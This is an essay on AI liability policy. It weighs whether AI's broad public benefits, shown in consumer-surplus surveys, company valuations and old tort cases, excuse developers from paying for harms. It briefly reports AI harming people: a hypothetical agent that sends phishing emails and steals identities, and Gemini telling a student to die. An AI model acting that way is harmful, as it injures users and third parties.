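# Does broad public benefit from AI defeat the claim that developers should pay for its risks?

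## The claim that developers should pay, and the objection that everyone benefits

When an AI system causes a loss, the developer, the business or person using the system, an insurer or the taxpayer may pay for it. If none of them does, the victim bears the loss. Liability law decides when a victim can pass the loss on to someone else, but how it applies to AI is unsettled in the United States. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who is liable when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, such as sending email or running commands on a computer) causes damage, or on how careful its developer has to be. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that existing liability law would do more for AI safety than new rules, and members of Congress and of several state legislatures have drafted liability bills.

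An economic argument for making developers pay is that a firm that pays for its accidents has a reason to prevent them. A fairness argument is that developers make money from an activity that puts other people at risk, so they should bear its costs. The usual reply to the fairness argument is that users, consumers and society at large also gain from AI, so developers are not profiting at the expense of people who get nothing.

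### The benefit-burden principle

The fairness argument rests on the benefit-burden principle, which holds that those who profit from a risky activity should bear the costs it imposes on others. Suppose a restaurant installs a wood-fired oven with a good spark guard, but once every few years a spark gets past the guard and burns a hole in the awning of the bookshop next door. The restaurant has done nothing wrong, but under the principle it should pay for the awning because it chose to run the oven and keeps the takings, while the bookseller did neither. In *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability*, the law professor Keating (2001) argues that the accident costs typical of an activity should presumptively fall on those who benefit from it, whether or not they are to blame, rather than on the victim or on people who have no connection with the activity.

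Keating sometimes refers to those who *profit* from the activity and sometimes to those who *benefit* from it, an ambiguity that hardly matters for ovens but matters a great deal for AI. A diner who enjoys the pizza benefits without profiting. If the principle covers diners, they should help pay for the awning.

Economists would call the burnt awning a negative externality, meaning a cost of an activity that falls on people outside the transaction (here, the deal between restaurant and diner). A benefit that falls on outsiders is a positive externality. In *Corporations Choose Differently*, the philosopher Abbas gives an example of how a negative externality changes a firm's decision. A company is thinking of fracking for gas, which will cause small earthquakes however careful it is. It judges projects by their Sharpe ratio, the expected return above that of safe government bonds, divided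 by how much the return varies. If the company owns the surrounding land, the earthquakes will damage its own buildings. It then expects a return of 8% with a variability of 6%, and with bonds at 2% the ratio is (8 − 2)/6 = 1. That is too low, so it drops the project. If neighbours own the land and cannot claim against a careful company, the expected return rises to 10%, the variability falls to 4%, and the ratio becomes (10 − 2)/4 = 2. The company drills. The figures are invented, but the gas, the earthquakes and the value to customers are the same in both versions, which differ only in who bears the damage.

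Whether the neighbours can claim depends on the legal standard. The ordinary standard is negligence, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes even if it took all reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that negligence law already covers AI developers and that strict liability might apply to them in some circumstances. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, describes a bill now in the New Jersey legislature that would impose strict liability on chatbot providers for injuries to their users. The benefit-burden principle matters most under strict liability, because when a developer has been careless, that is reason enough to make it pay, regardless of who profited.

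### Three things developers might owe

People who invoke the principle against AI developers may be asking for any of three payments.

A claim for payment after harm has happened needs a victim, a loss and a causal link to the AI system. Senator Josh Hawley made this claim at a hearing on AI break-ins, saying that if an AI product shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He and Senator Chris Murphy have since introduced a bill on AI hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). In the House, Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a "CLAIM Act" that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Hawley's announced plan was to make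 firms liable for *reckless* design, so it relies on fault, and the benefit-burden principle would go further.

Payment for exposure to risk is due whether or not an accident ever happens, as if a restaurant paid the bookseller next door every year for the risk from its oven. Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn have proposed a rule of this kind, called the Risk Compensation Principle. Such a rule has a practical advantage where the possible harm is very large, because a promise to pay after a catastrophe may be worth little. As van der Merwe and colleagues note, a victim can collect no more than the company has.

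Some people expect transformative AI to bring its owners exceptionally large profits and want the public to have a share of this windfall. This claim applies even if there is no accident and no one is harmed, and its size depends on the profit, whereas the other two claims depend on the loss or the risk. The benefit-burden principle is not enough to support it, because a rule about who bears costs does not by itself determine who gets the surplus. The missing step might be that the public helped to finance the profit. Abbas says that the fracking company's neighbours in effect underwrite part of its risk without sharing in the return. An investor in that position would expect a dividend, but Abbas concludes only that the company must compensate the people it harms.

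### The objection, step by step

Developers appeal to public benefit when liability comes up. In April 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would free developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the protection would apply only if the developer had published a safety plan and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. In a statement that Quartz (2026) reprinted, OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said that such approaches reduce the risk of serious harm "while still allowing this technology to get into the hands of the people" and businesses of Illinois. OpenAI's rival Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". At the Senate hearing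 where Hawley spoke, Senator Joni Ernst appealed to the national interest. She acknowledged the fears about AI but pointed to its uses in law enforcement and the military, and said that "we must continue to innovate" so as not to fall behind China.

Neither Radice nor Ernst spelled out why a benefit to the people of Illinois, or to the country, should leave an injured person unpaid. One possible reason is that liability would hold back useful AI, which is a prediction about incentives. The public-benefit objection in the strict sense is a claim about fairness, and it would stand even if liability held nothing back. Written out in full, it runs roughly like this:

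1. The benefit-burden principle applies to a firm only if the firm profits at the expense of people who gain nothing from its activity.
2. Nearly everyone gains from AI: those who pay for it, those who use it free, and those who get cheaper goods, better medicine or a stronger economy because others use it.
3. So nearly everyone whom AI puts at risk also gains from it.
4. So AI developers do not profit at the expense of people who gain nothing.
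5. So the benefit-burden principle does not apply to AI developers.

Step 3 more or less follows from step 2, but it is too weak to support the objection, because a person can gain from AI and lose far more by it. Someone who saves $50 a year through cheaper services and then loses $20,000 to an AI-assisted theft is among the beneficiaries, but it would be odd to tell them that this settles the matter. For the objection to work, the people at risk must gain *enough* to make up for that risk, and no figure for the total benefit of AI can establish that they do.

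The first premise is also open to attack, because it differs from Keating's version of the principle. In that version, the presumption applies to whoever benefits from the activity, even if the victim also benefits a little. The restaurant should still pay the awning bill even if the bookseller sometimes eats there. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues similarly that it makes sense to charge firms for the harm their pollution does, even when it comes from making electricity or steel, which nearly everyone uses.

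The objection's strength varies across the three payments, though. It looks weakest against a claim for harm that has happened, because by then an identifiable person has suffered an identifiable loss. It is stronger against a claim for mere exposure to risk. Before anything has gone wrong, the benefits a person already enjoys may well outweigh a small chance of harm, in which case those benefits are a sort of payment in kind. Against the windfall claim, how strong it is depends mainly on how much of AI's value users already receive without any transfer from the owners.

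### Who the parties are

"Everyone" includes people with very different relationships to a developer. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts the people involved in a decision about risk into three roles: those exposed to the risk, those who benefit, and those who decide. One person can have more than one role. With AI, the roles combine roughly as follows.

- **Owners** are the shareholders and founders of the developer. They benefit through profits and the value of their shares, and they (or the managers they appoint) decide how much risk to run.
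- **Paying users** are people and businesses who buy access. They gain consumer surplus, which is what the product is worth to them beyond its price. A business that deploys an AI system also makes decisions that can put others at risk.
- **Free users** gain without paying money. Like paying users, they chose the product and can leave it.
- **Exposed non-users at home** are people or organisations whom an AI system puts at risk although they do not use it or never agreed to the exposure. Weil imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, whereupon the agent sends phishing emails and steals strangers' identities. The strangers had no dealings with the user or the developer.
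- **People abroad** may face the same risks without a vote in the developer's country and without a share in the taxes it pays there.

Weil argues that users have some protection that third parties lack. A user harmed by a product can switch to a competitor or demand compensation, so a developer that wants to keep its customers has to care about that harm. The strangers who received the phishing emails were not customers, so the developer could not lose their business. Weil also groups users with developers, because both keep the benefits of the activity while many of its harms fall on outsiders. This counts against the objection, because the more widely users benefit, the more people profit from a risk that others bear.

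### Three conclusions and a clinic

If the objection succeeds, even partly, it could mean that the developer owes nothing, that the developer owes less, or that someone else should pay. People who argue about AI and public benefit seldom say which they mean, but the three conclusions are very different, as an invented example shows.

An AI agent working for a stranger's business damages a small clinic's booking system, costing the clinic $50,000. That year, the developer's owners make $300,000 from the product, and its users get $700,000 of consumer surplus. The clinic does not use the product, but its accountant does, and so charges the clinic $5,000 less. The table shows each party's position at the end of the year, in thousands of dollars.

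| Rule | Owners | Users | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays in full | 250 | 700 | 5 |
| Developer owes nothing | 300 | 700 | −45 |
| Developer owes less | 255 | 700 | 0 |
| Users pay instead | 300 | 650 | 5 |

Every row adds up to 955, so society is $955,000 better off with the product whichever rule it adopts. This assumes that the rule does not change how much AI people build and use, which is open to question for strict liability. The large total makes the objection attractive, but it is no basis for deciding which rule is fair because it is the same under all of them. The clinic's position varies by $50,000 depending on the rule.

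The second row is the objection as written above. It has a partial counterpart in American law. When courts decide whether an activity is so dangerous that strict liability should apply, they weigh its value to society among other factors, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain. But a developer that wins on this point escapes only strict liability and still has to pay for harm it causes through carelessness. The Illinois bill would have gone much further by protecting developers who were careless but not reckless.

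The third row applies set-off, which means reducing compensation by the value of a benefit the injured person received. The clinic saved $5,000 through AI, so the developer pays $45,000. Even this deduction may be open to question, because the clinic did not choose the saving, which came through the accountant's fees. A benefit that a person chose to accept seems a better ground for a deduction. The deduction also cannot exceed the benefit this clinic received, so the $700,000 that went to users does not affect it.

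The last row gives the most weight to the claim that everyone benefits, and it still compensates the victim in full. Keating cites a 1991 California decision, *Mary M. v. City of Los Angeles*, in which the court held that the community should bear the costs of police abuse because it gains so much from policing. For AI, the money could come from a tax or a levy on users. It could also come through the developer, which would pay the clinic and then raise its prices; the part of the cost that customers end up paying is the pass-through. Abbas recommends something close to this for risky but valuable industries, where those who benefit would pay the full price and some of the money would go to the victims. If that is right, the fact that users gain is no reason to exempt the developer from paying, since the developer may simply be the most convenient party to collect the money from them.

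Owners and users could also split the $50,000 in proportion to their gains, with owners paying $15,000 and users $35,000. But if a court cut the developer's bill to $15,000 because users had received most of the benefit, and nobody collected from the users, the clinic would be $30,000 worse off for the year.

### Four questions for any case

Which of these conclusions holds, if any does, depends on facts that differ from one use of AI to another.

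1. *Who gained, and how much?* The owners' profit, the users' surplus and the gains of outsiders need separate figures, because a single total hides how the parties divide it.
2. *Who was exposed to the risk?* This includes people who came to no harm, since they may have a claim for the exposure itself.
3. *Did they agree to it?* Using a product is some evidence of consent to its known risks. It is much poorer evidence of consent to risks that the developer did not disclose, and it says nothing about people who do not use the product.
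4. *Did the gain reach the people exposed, and did it cover their loss?* If it reached them, covered the loss, and they had agreed to the bargain, there is a good case that the developer owes them nothing. If they accepted a gain that covers only part of the loss, the developer may owe less. If the gain went mostly to other people, the objection gives a reason to ask those other people for money, and the injured person should still be paid.

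## Consumer chatbots: how the gains are divided between users and owners

Consumer chatbots provide the best evidence for the public-benefit objection. Most people who use ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude pay little or nothing for them, and a group of economists has estimated that American users gain far more from these tools than the developers charge. Critics reply that the developers' shareholders gain the most, since investors now value OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $1 trillion each. The estimate of users' gains and the company valuations measure different things, so they need to be adjusted before they can be compared.

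### What users would want for a month without AI

In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,908 American adults who use generative AI, which produces text, images or other material on request, for *What is Generative AI Worth?* They offered each person a single amount, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and asked whether they would accept it to give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning.

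A single yes or no reveals little about the person who gives it. Someone who refuses $20 might settle for $21 or hold out for $2,000. But because the offers were random, the people who saw $20 were much like the people who saw $200, so the share of refusals at each price shows how valuations vary across the whole group. The economists fitted a smooth curve to those shares, in which the probability that a user accepts an offer of *p* dollars is

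P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

where α and β are the two numbers that make the curve fit the answers best. The median valuation is the offer that half of users would accept. On this curve it equals e^(−α/β), which came to $11.48 a month. The mean valuation is the area under the curve of refusals, because each extra dollar on the price axis adds the share of users who would still hold out at that price. The economists measured that area from $0 to $500 and got $124.50 a month.

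To get from the average user to the whole country, they multiplied by the number of users. Other researchers had found that 56% of American adults used generative AI in late 2025, which gives about 115 million users aged 18 to 64. The sum is then

$124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 months = $172.3 billion a year.

The payment someone would ask for in exchange for giving up a paid chatbot subscription for a month counts as consumer surplus because it should already allow for the fee they would save.

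The same calculation for July 2025 had given $116 billion. The team has since repeated the survey, and Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports $183 billion for July 2026, up 58% in a year. Between March and July 2026, the average value per user fell slightly, but the total rose because more people were using the tools.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with an estimated $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide paid the main developers in 2025. On those figures, American users alone kept about $12 in surplus for every dollar consumers worldwide paid. In earlier slides titled *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, Collis estimated that US consumer surplus in 2024 was $97 billion and revenue was roughly $7 billion, so that about 93% of the gains went to consumers.

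A split like this has precedents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2004 study by the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators kept only about 3% of the social value of the main new technologies of the later twentieth century. If AI follows the same pattern, its developers will keep a few cents of each dollar of value they create, and a defender of the objection can fairly ask why they should pay for all the harm when they receive the smallest share of the benefit.

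The survey has weaknesses, but they do not all inflate the total. Nobody who said yes lost access or received the money, and people may answer a hypothetical question carelessly. This does not necessarily lead them to exaggerate. When Collis compared the two methods for Facebook, valuations with real money at stake were 3.5 times as high as hypothetical ones. The $500 cap also lowers the estimate, since 12% of the people who saw the top offer refused it. Two other weaknesses could raise the estimate. People usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, and keen users are probably more common among people who fill in online surveys than in the country as a whole. The true total could be much higher or lower than $172 billion, but it is very unlikely to be small.

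### How evenly the surplus is spread

The objection depends on a large total gain and, in its second premise, on *nearly everyone* gaining. The gap between the mean of $124.50 and the median of $11.48 weakens that second premise. Half of the users value the tools at less than $11.48 a month. Even if they all valued the tools at exactly that sum, they would contribute only half of it, $5.74, to the average of $124.50, so this half of users receives under 5% of the surplus. In Collis's survey of late 2024, 44% of the users who were offered $1 to go without AI for a month accepted.

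At the adoption rate in the study, 44% of adults aged 18 to 64, or about 91 million people, did not use the tools. The study does not count anyone over 64. Some non-users will gain indirectly, like the clinic whose accountant charged it less, but the survey could not measure this because it screened them out.

How often people used the tools best predicted how much they valued them. The median valuation was $36.90 a month higher among regular users than among infrequent users, and people who used AI at work valued it at $9.10 more than those who did not. Income was only weakly related to value, and college graduates and city dwellers did not value the tools systematically more than other people. This supports the objection somewhat, because the surplus is concentrated among regular users, who are not especially likely to be rich.

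Suppose, for illustration, that every American has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $20,000 to a thief who uses AI. The average loss is $20 per person a year. The median user gains about $138 a year from chatbots, leaving them $118 ahead, which is consistent with the idea that the benefits compensate users in kind for the risk. Someone who does not use AI is $20 worse off on average, unless cheaper goods or services make up the difference. A median user who is robbed would need about 145 years of chatbot surplus to recover the loss.

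Even a user who comes out ahead has not agreed with the developer to bear this risk. The $138 a year comes from the user's own conversations with a chatbot, while the theft comes from somebody else's use of AI, so a user who gave up the chatbot would lose the $138 without changing the chance of theft. Chatbot surplus is an accepted benefit in the sense that the user chose to take it, but the user accepted help with recipes and spreadsheets, and perhaps the risk of bad advice, and it is a stretch to count this as consent to the risk from other people's agents.

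The benefit is also hard to attribute to any one developer. The survey question covered all AI tools together, and the average respondent used 2.6 of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Using several tools did not significantly raise a person's valuation either, which they take as a possible sign that one tool can largely replace another. In that case, users would lose little if any one developer disappeared, because they would switch to another. A developer facing a claim therefore cannot treat the $172 billion as its own contribution, let alone deduct a share of it from what it owes a victim who uses a competitor's product. It could truthfully reply that every developer helps keep chatbots cheap by competing, but that is a much smaller claim.

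### Revenues, losses and share prices

The comparison with $14.2 billion of revenue understates the owners' side. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took that figure from a July 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner and used it for consumer sales only. Developers now earn much of their money from businesses, which provide most of OpenAI's revenue, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion that quarter, according to a Bloomberg figure cited by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Together, the two companies took in nearly twice as much in three months as the study's $14.2 billion for all of 2025.

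However, a fair comparison that adds business revenue to the owners' side must also add business customers' gains to the users' side. A firm that pays for Claude presumably expects to get more out of it than it pays, so business customers have a surplus too. The household survey captures at most part of that surplus, because about half of the respondents used AI for work but valued only their own access. None of these studies measured the rest.

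OpenAI's revenue also does not mean it makes a profit. Landymore's November article puts its third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, and his December article, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026), puts it at $13.5 billion. Both figures exceed the quarter's revenue. The December article also reports that sales are levelling off, with annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier.

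Anthropic's accounts became public in October, when it filed an S-1, the document a company must publish before it sells shares on an American stock exchange. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion. Of that loss, $72.4 billion is an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it would have to hand over, and it had to record the increase as a loss. The noteholders gained from that increase, as other shareholders did. The operating loss was only $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

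These losses do not excuse developers from paying for AI's risks, even if they mean that developers are not yet profiting at anyone's expense. A restaurant that loses money in its first year still owes the bookseller for the awning its oven damaged. The owner lit the oven in the hope of profit, and the wages and rent that caused the loss are not the bookseller's concern. Losses are an even weaker excuse for AI developers, because their owners can profit before the company does by selling shares at a price that already reflects the profits investors expect.

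Investors value these companies highly. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares at $83 each on 19 November, in the largest stock-market debut ever. The shares closed that day at $97.17, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026).

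Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for individual investors. The whole offering was a little over 5% of the company at the offer price, so the individuals' portion came to about 1% of the company at most. Shares in general are much more concentrated than chatbot use. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the richest 1% of the population own 54% of publicly traded American shares, compared with roughly 35% of total wealth. The critics are right that someone who gains from AI as a shareholder is likely to be far richer than someone who gains as a user.

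AI enriches the owners of the developers' suppliers as well as the developers' own shareholders. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which will go to the companies that run data centres and, through them, to chip designers such as Nvidia. These suppliers can profit from AI while the developer is still losing money, so counting only the gains to OpenAI and Anthropic would leave out some of the most secure gains in the industry.

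### Comparing a share price with a year of surplus

At the prices above, OpenAI and Anthropic are together worth $3 trillion, about sixteen times the $183 billion that American users gain each year. Comparing these figures is like comparing the price of a house with one year's rent, so the gap doesn't settle the argument in the critics' favour. A company's value is a *stock*, the amount investors will pay today for all the profits they expect it to make in future. Consumer surplus is a *flow*, the amount users gain each year.

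The users' yearly gain has to be converted to a present value before it can be compared fairly with the two companies' combined value. A yearly gain *S* that grows forever at a rate *g*, discounted at a rate *r*, is worth *S* / (*r* − *g*) today. At a discount rate of 8%, $183 billion a year is worth 183 / 0.08, or about $2.3 trillion, with no growth, and 183 / 0.05, or about $3.7 trillion, with growth of 3% a year. These rates are only illustrative, but at them the users' gain is about the same size as the companies' combined value.

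At a discount rate of 8% and with no growth, a value of $3 trillion requires profits of $240 billion a year. Neither company earns anything like that, so shareholders are paying for future profits that may never come, while users are already benefiting. This year alone, users gain far more than shareholders, partly because OpenAI's investors are covering the losses on a service that most people use for free.

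The users' and owners' figures are still not comparable in several respects. The users' figure is net of what they pay, so the owners' figure should be the value of their shares minus the money investors put in. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its stock-market debut, by Mowshowitz's count, and raised another $81 billion in it. Subtracting both leaves a gain of about $1.5 trillion. Most of this went to founders, staff and early investors, while people who bought shares at $83 paid a price that already included the expected profits.

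The two sides also cover different markets. Share prices depend on expected profits from businesses and from customers abroad, whereas the surplus figure covers only American consumers and includes the value they get from Google's and Microsoft's tools. If investors are right, a growth rate of 3% is probably too low for users. OpenAI and Anthropic would deserve to be worth $3 trillion only if people came to find AI much more useful than they do now, and users would share in that benefit.

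How the gains are divided between users and owners depends on prices. OpenAI began to show advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called a "last resort". To become profitable, a company losing more than $10 billion a quarter must cut its costs or take more from its customers, including some of what is now consumer surplus. Nordhaus's 3% is an average over many industries, most of which had time for competitors to copy the innovation and bring the price down. A few developers might keep a larger share if they stay well ahead of competitors, and a smaller one if open models catch up.

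Users and owners both gain enormously, and the evidence does not support the claim that nearly all of the gain goes to users or the claim that it goes mainly to owners. The split matters less to who should pay than either side tends to suppose. In the clinic example, users received 70% of the surplus and owners 30%, but the clinic would have lost $50,000 whatever the split. A different split would have changed how much each group could fairly contribute. If owners keep little, there is a case for letting them recover the cost through higher prices, although liability might also reduce how much useful AI gets built. If owners keep a lot, they can pay out of profits, and even a small share of a very large total would cover many losses the size of the clinic's.

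### Costs missing from both figures

Neither a share price nor a survey of users includes the harm AI does to other people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that theirs is not a full welfare analysis, because it leaves out developers' own gains and all externalities, good or bad, such as addiction, the loss of expertise and changes in the pace of scientific discovery. The $172 billion is therefore a gross benefit to one group, and we can't infer from it whether society is better off, let alone whether any particular person is.

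The same person might benefit from AI as a chatbot user and be harmed by it as a worker. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they did not find that AI was displacing workers across the economy. If AI accounts for a good part of that gap, it may be one reason a young programmer cannot find a first job. That programmer may well use a chatbot every day, including to write applications, and at the median valuation would receive $138 of surplus a year from it while earning no salary.

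That programmer's loss does not by itself show that a developer owes them anything. People do not normally have a claim against a competitor who does the same work more cheaply, and few would want a rule that made every inventor compensate every trade the invention hurt. The programmer's loss is more like an ordinary loss to competition than like the burnt awning, so it supports a share of the windfall, or public help with retraining, better than a claim for damages. Still, anyone who uses the surplus figure to argue that everyone has gained has to count such losses too. In the March 2026 survey, about 20% of AI users thought it very or somewhat likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years.

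Company filings can show which costs developers expect to bear. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, must describe their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. If harm to outsiders regularly cost the company money through lawsuits, fines or lost sales, it would be a risk to investors and should appear in the filings.

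*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 incidents in which an AI system had caused harm with 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had supplied or used such systems. Language models sorted the incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk, and a human coder agreed closely with the results on a sample. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after the event. In half of these, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not do so in its next regular filing.

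Two incidents from November 2024 involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, show the difference. In one, Gemini told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet's filings had warned of. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, threatening their income. Alphabet disclosed no such risk before or after. The outlets count as exposed non-users here because they had not agreed to let a change in Google's software remove most of their readers.

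Across the sample, companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2% of incidents involving disinformation, damage to the supply of news or the concentration of power. Companies missed 41% of the incidents that hurt individuals or organisations and 78% of those that hurt society at large. Disclosure has improved in most areas, and the share of incidents with none fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but it has barely improved for harms to society.

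When a company does not disclose a harm, either the harm cost it too little to mention or the company left out a significant cost. Allmendinger and colleagues could not observe costs, so they could not tell which, but they think the first is more likely for harms to society because no single victim could sue. If so, these harms are externalities in the strict sense. The researchers also note that companies describe AI's benefits as shared with society, while the risks they disclose in their filings are those to investors. Securities law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, so this is not evidence of bad faith, but outsiders cannot rely on these disclosures to learn what risks they themselves face.

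The study covers much more than chatbots, and many of its incidents involve Tesla's driver-assistance systems. It also leaves out private companies, which is a serious gap because OpenAI alone was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Anthropic was also private until November. In the roughly 94 pages of risk factors in its S-1, Nolan found an estimate that 5–7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. On revenue of $33.1 billion for the first nine months, that would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Many breaches of a usage policy harm nobody. But to the extent that some of those customers were running scams, the company received money from the activity that injured the victims, and the benefit-burden principle applies very directly to that money.

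### Giving shares away, and selling them to everyone

If the trouble with shareholder gains is that they go to so few people, the owners could spread them more widely. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they plan to give away 80% of their equity. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) puts the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price, which would leave the founders with an average of about $4 billion each. Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Together, the founders' pledge and the fund come to about an eighth of the company. With staff pledges and matching gifts from the company, the total for philanthropy could be considerable.

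The two commitments are a substantial but partial answer to the claim that the public should share in a windfall. Seven-eighths of the company is outside them. The gifts also depend on a share price that could fall and on the donors' choice of causes. Mowshowitz notes that the founders keep control of Anthropic through a special class of share, so the same people still decide how much risk to run, even though the pledge changes who benefits.

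The pledge hardly answers a claim for harm. A restaurateur who gives his takings to a children's hospital has done something admirable, but the bookseller still has a hole in her awning. The gift also doesn't show that he never profited, since he had to have the money before he could give it away. A charitable fund could pay victims of AI accidents, and if Anthropic's did so, the objection would be much stronger, but the fund would then be a way of paying compensation, which the objection was supposed to make unnecessary.

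Another remedy is to let more people become owners. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies developing artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can do) sell shares to buyers worldwide. In his example, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, while shares with more votes might go only to founders and to citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI. Governments, pension funds and charities could also buy shares, and the host government would promise not to seize the company or impose special punitive taxes on it. Anthropic's stock-market debut has taken it some way towards this model.

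Bostrom argues that open ownership would be fairer than a takeover by the American government. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If all Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, which is lower but still extremely unequal. He acknowledges that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, but asks what realistic alternative would give them more, and suggests that public bodies and charities could buy shares on their behalf.

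Owning shares would help some people. A translator who expects AI to take her work could buy shares that will rise in value if it does, which is a kind of insurance. But she needs savings to buy them, and she pays the market price, which already includes the profits that investors expect. The owners who sell to her collect that value at once. In the restaurant example, Bostrom's proposal allows the bookseller to buy a stake in the restaurant next door. She would then have spent her own money to bear a small part of the cost of any awning it burns, including hers. Under the Risk Compensation Principle, which Bostrom also helped to propose, the restaurant would pay her for the risk.

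## A brick kiln, a steam boiler and oil: the argument in court

The bookseller with the burnt awning is invented, but judges have ruled on similar claims. Some considered the argument that a victim who shares in an activity's benefits has, in effect, already been paid for its harms. An English judge rejected it in 1862, in a case about brick kilns, and a New York court accepted it in 1873, in a case about a steam boiler. In 2018 a federal judge in California raised a similar idea about oil but decided the case on other grounds.

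### A boiler in Schuylerville

The Saratoga Paper Company ran a mill in Schuylerville, New York, next to Harvey Losee's land and buildings. According to an 1868 ruling in *Losee v. Buchanan*, the mill used a very large rotary iron boiler to prepare straw. An explosion threw the boiler onto Losee's property. He sued the company, two of its directors and the Clutes, who had made the boiler.

The boiler had leaked before the explosion, and one of its heads (the plates that close the ends) had given way earlier. The company's engineer had lowered the steam pressure from 120 to 110 and thought that would make it safe. A jury found the company negligent but cleared the two directors. Losee argued that the directors should pay anyway, because throwing a boiler onto someone's land is a trespass however careful everyone has been. The court rejected that argument in *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873). The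 famous passage about the general good therefore concerns two men whom a jury had cleared of negligence. Losee already had a finding of negligence against the company.

Commissioner Earl, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that members of a civilised society give up some of their natural rights and get more in return. Everybody needs factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads, so a person who runs them on his own land with proper care need not pay for the damage they do by accident. His neighbour has already received compensation through "the general good, in which he shares", and the right to put the same things on his own land.

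Earl did not think public benefit excused everything. A careless owner still had to pay, and so did one whose machinery was a nuisance, such as a steam engine that continually shook the house next door. He also approved of an older New York decision, *Hay v. The Cohoes Company*, in which a canal company blasted rock and the fragments hit a neighbour's house. The company had to pay even though nobody had shown it was careless.

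That decision is a problem for the argument from the general good. Earl lists canals among the things civilisation needs, so if a share in the general good repaid Losee for his buildings, it should also have repaid Hay for his house. Earl distinguished the cases by saying that blasting was bound to throw rock, whereas the boiler exploded by accident. That may be a good reason to treat the two owners differently, but it has nothing to do with how much the neighbour gained, which is the same whether the damage was accidental or inevitable.

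### Bramwell's test

*Bamford v Turnley* (1862) concerned smoke and fumes that spread from Turnley's brick kilns over the land of his neighbour, Bamford. According to Lake's case brief, *Bamford v. Turnley*, the kilns stood as far from Bamford as possible, and Turnley argued that making bricks there benefited the public. He won at trial but lost on appeal. The appeal court held that choosing a proper place on his land for the kilns was no defence to a claim for damages.

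One of the appeal judges, Baron Bramwell ("Baron" was the title of a judge of the Court of Exchequer), pointed out that the public is only the individuals who make it up. An activity is therefore for the public benefit only if the gains to some of them exceed the losses to others. In that case, the people who gain can pay the people who lose and still have something left. Bramwell's example was a railway, which is worth building only if it is worth more than the land it occupies. No one thought that this entitled the railway to take the land without paying for it.

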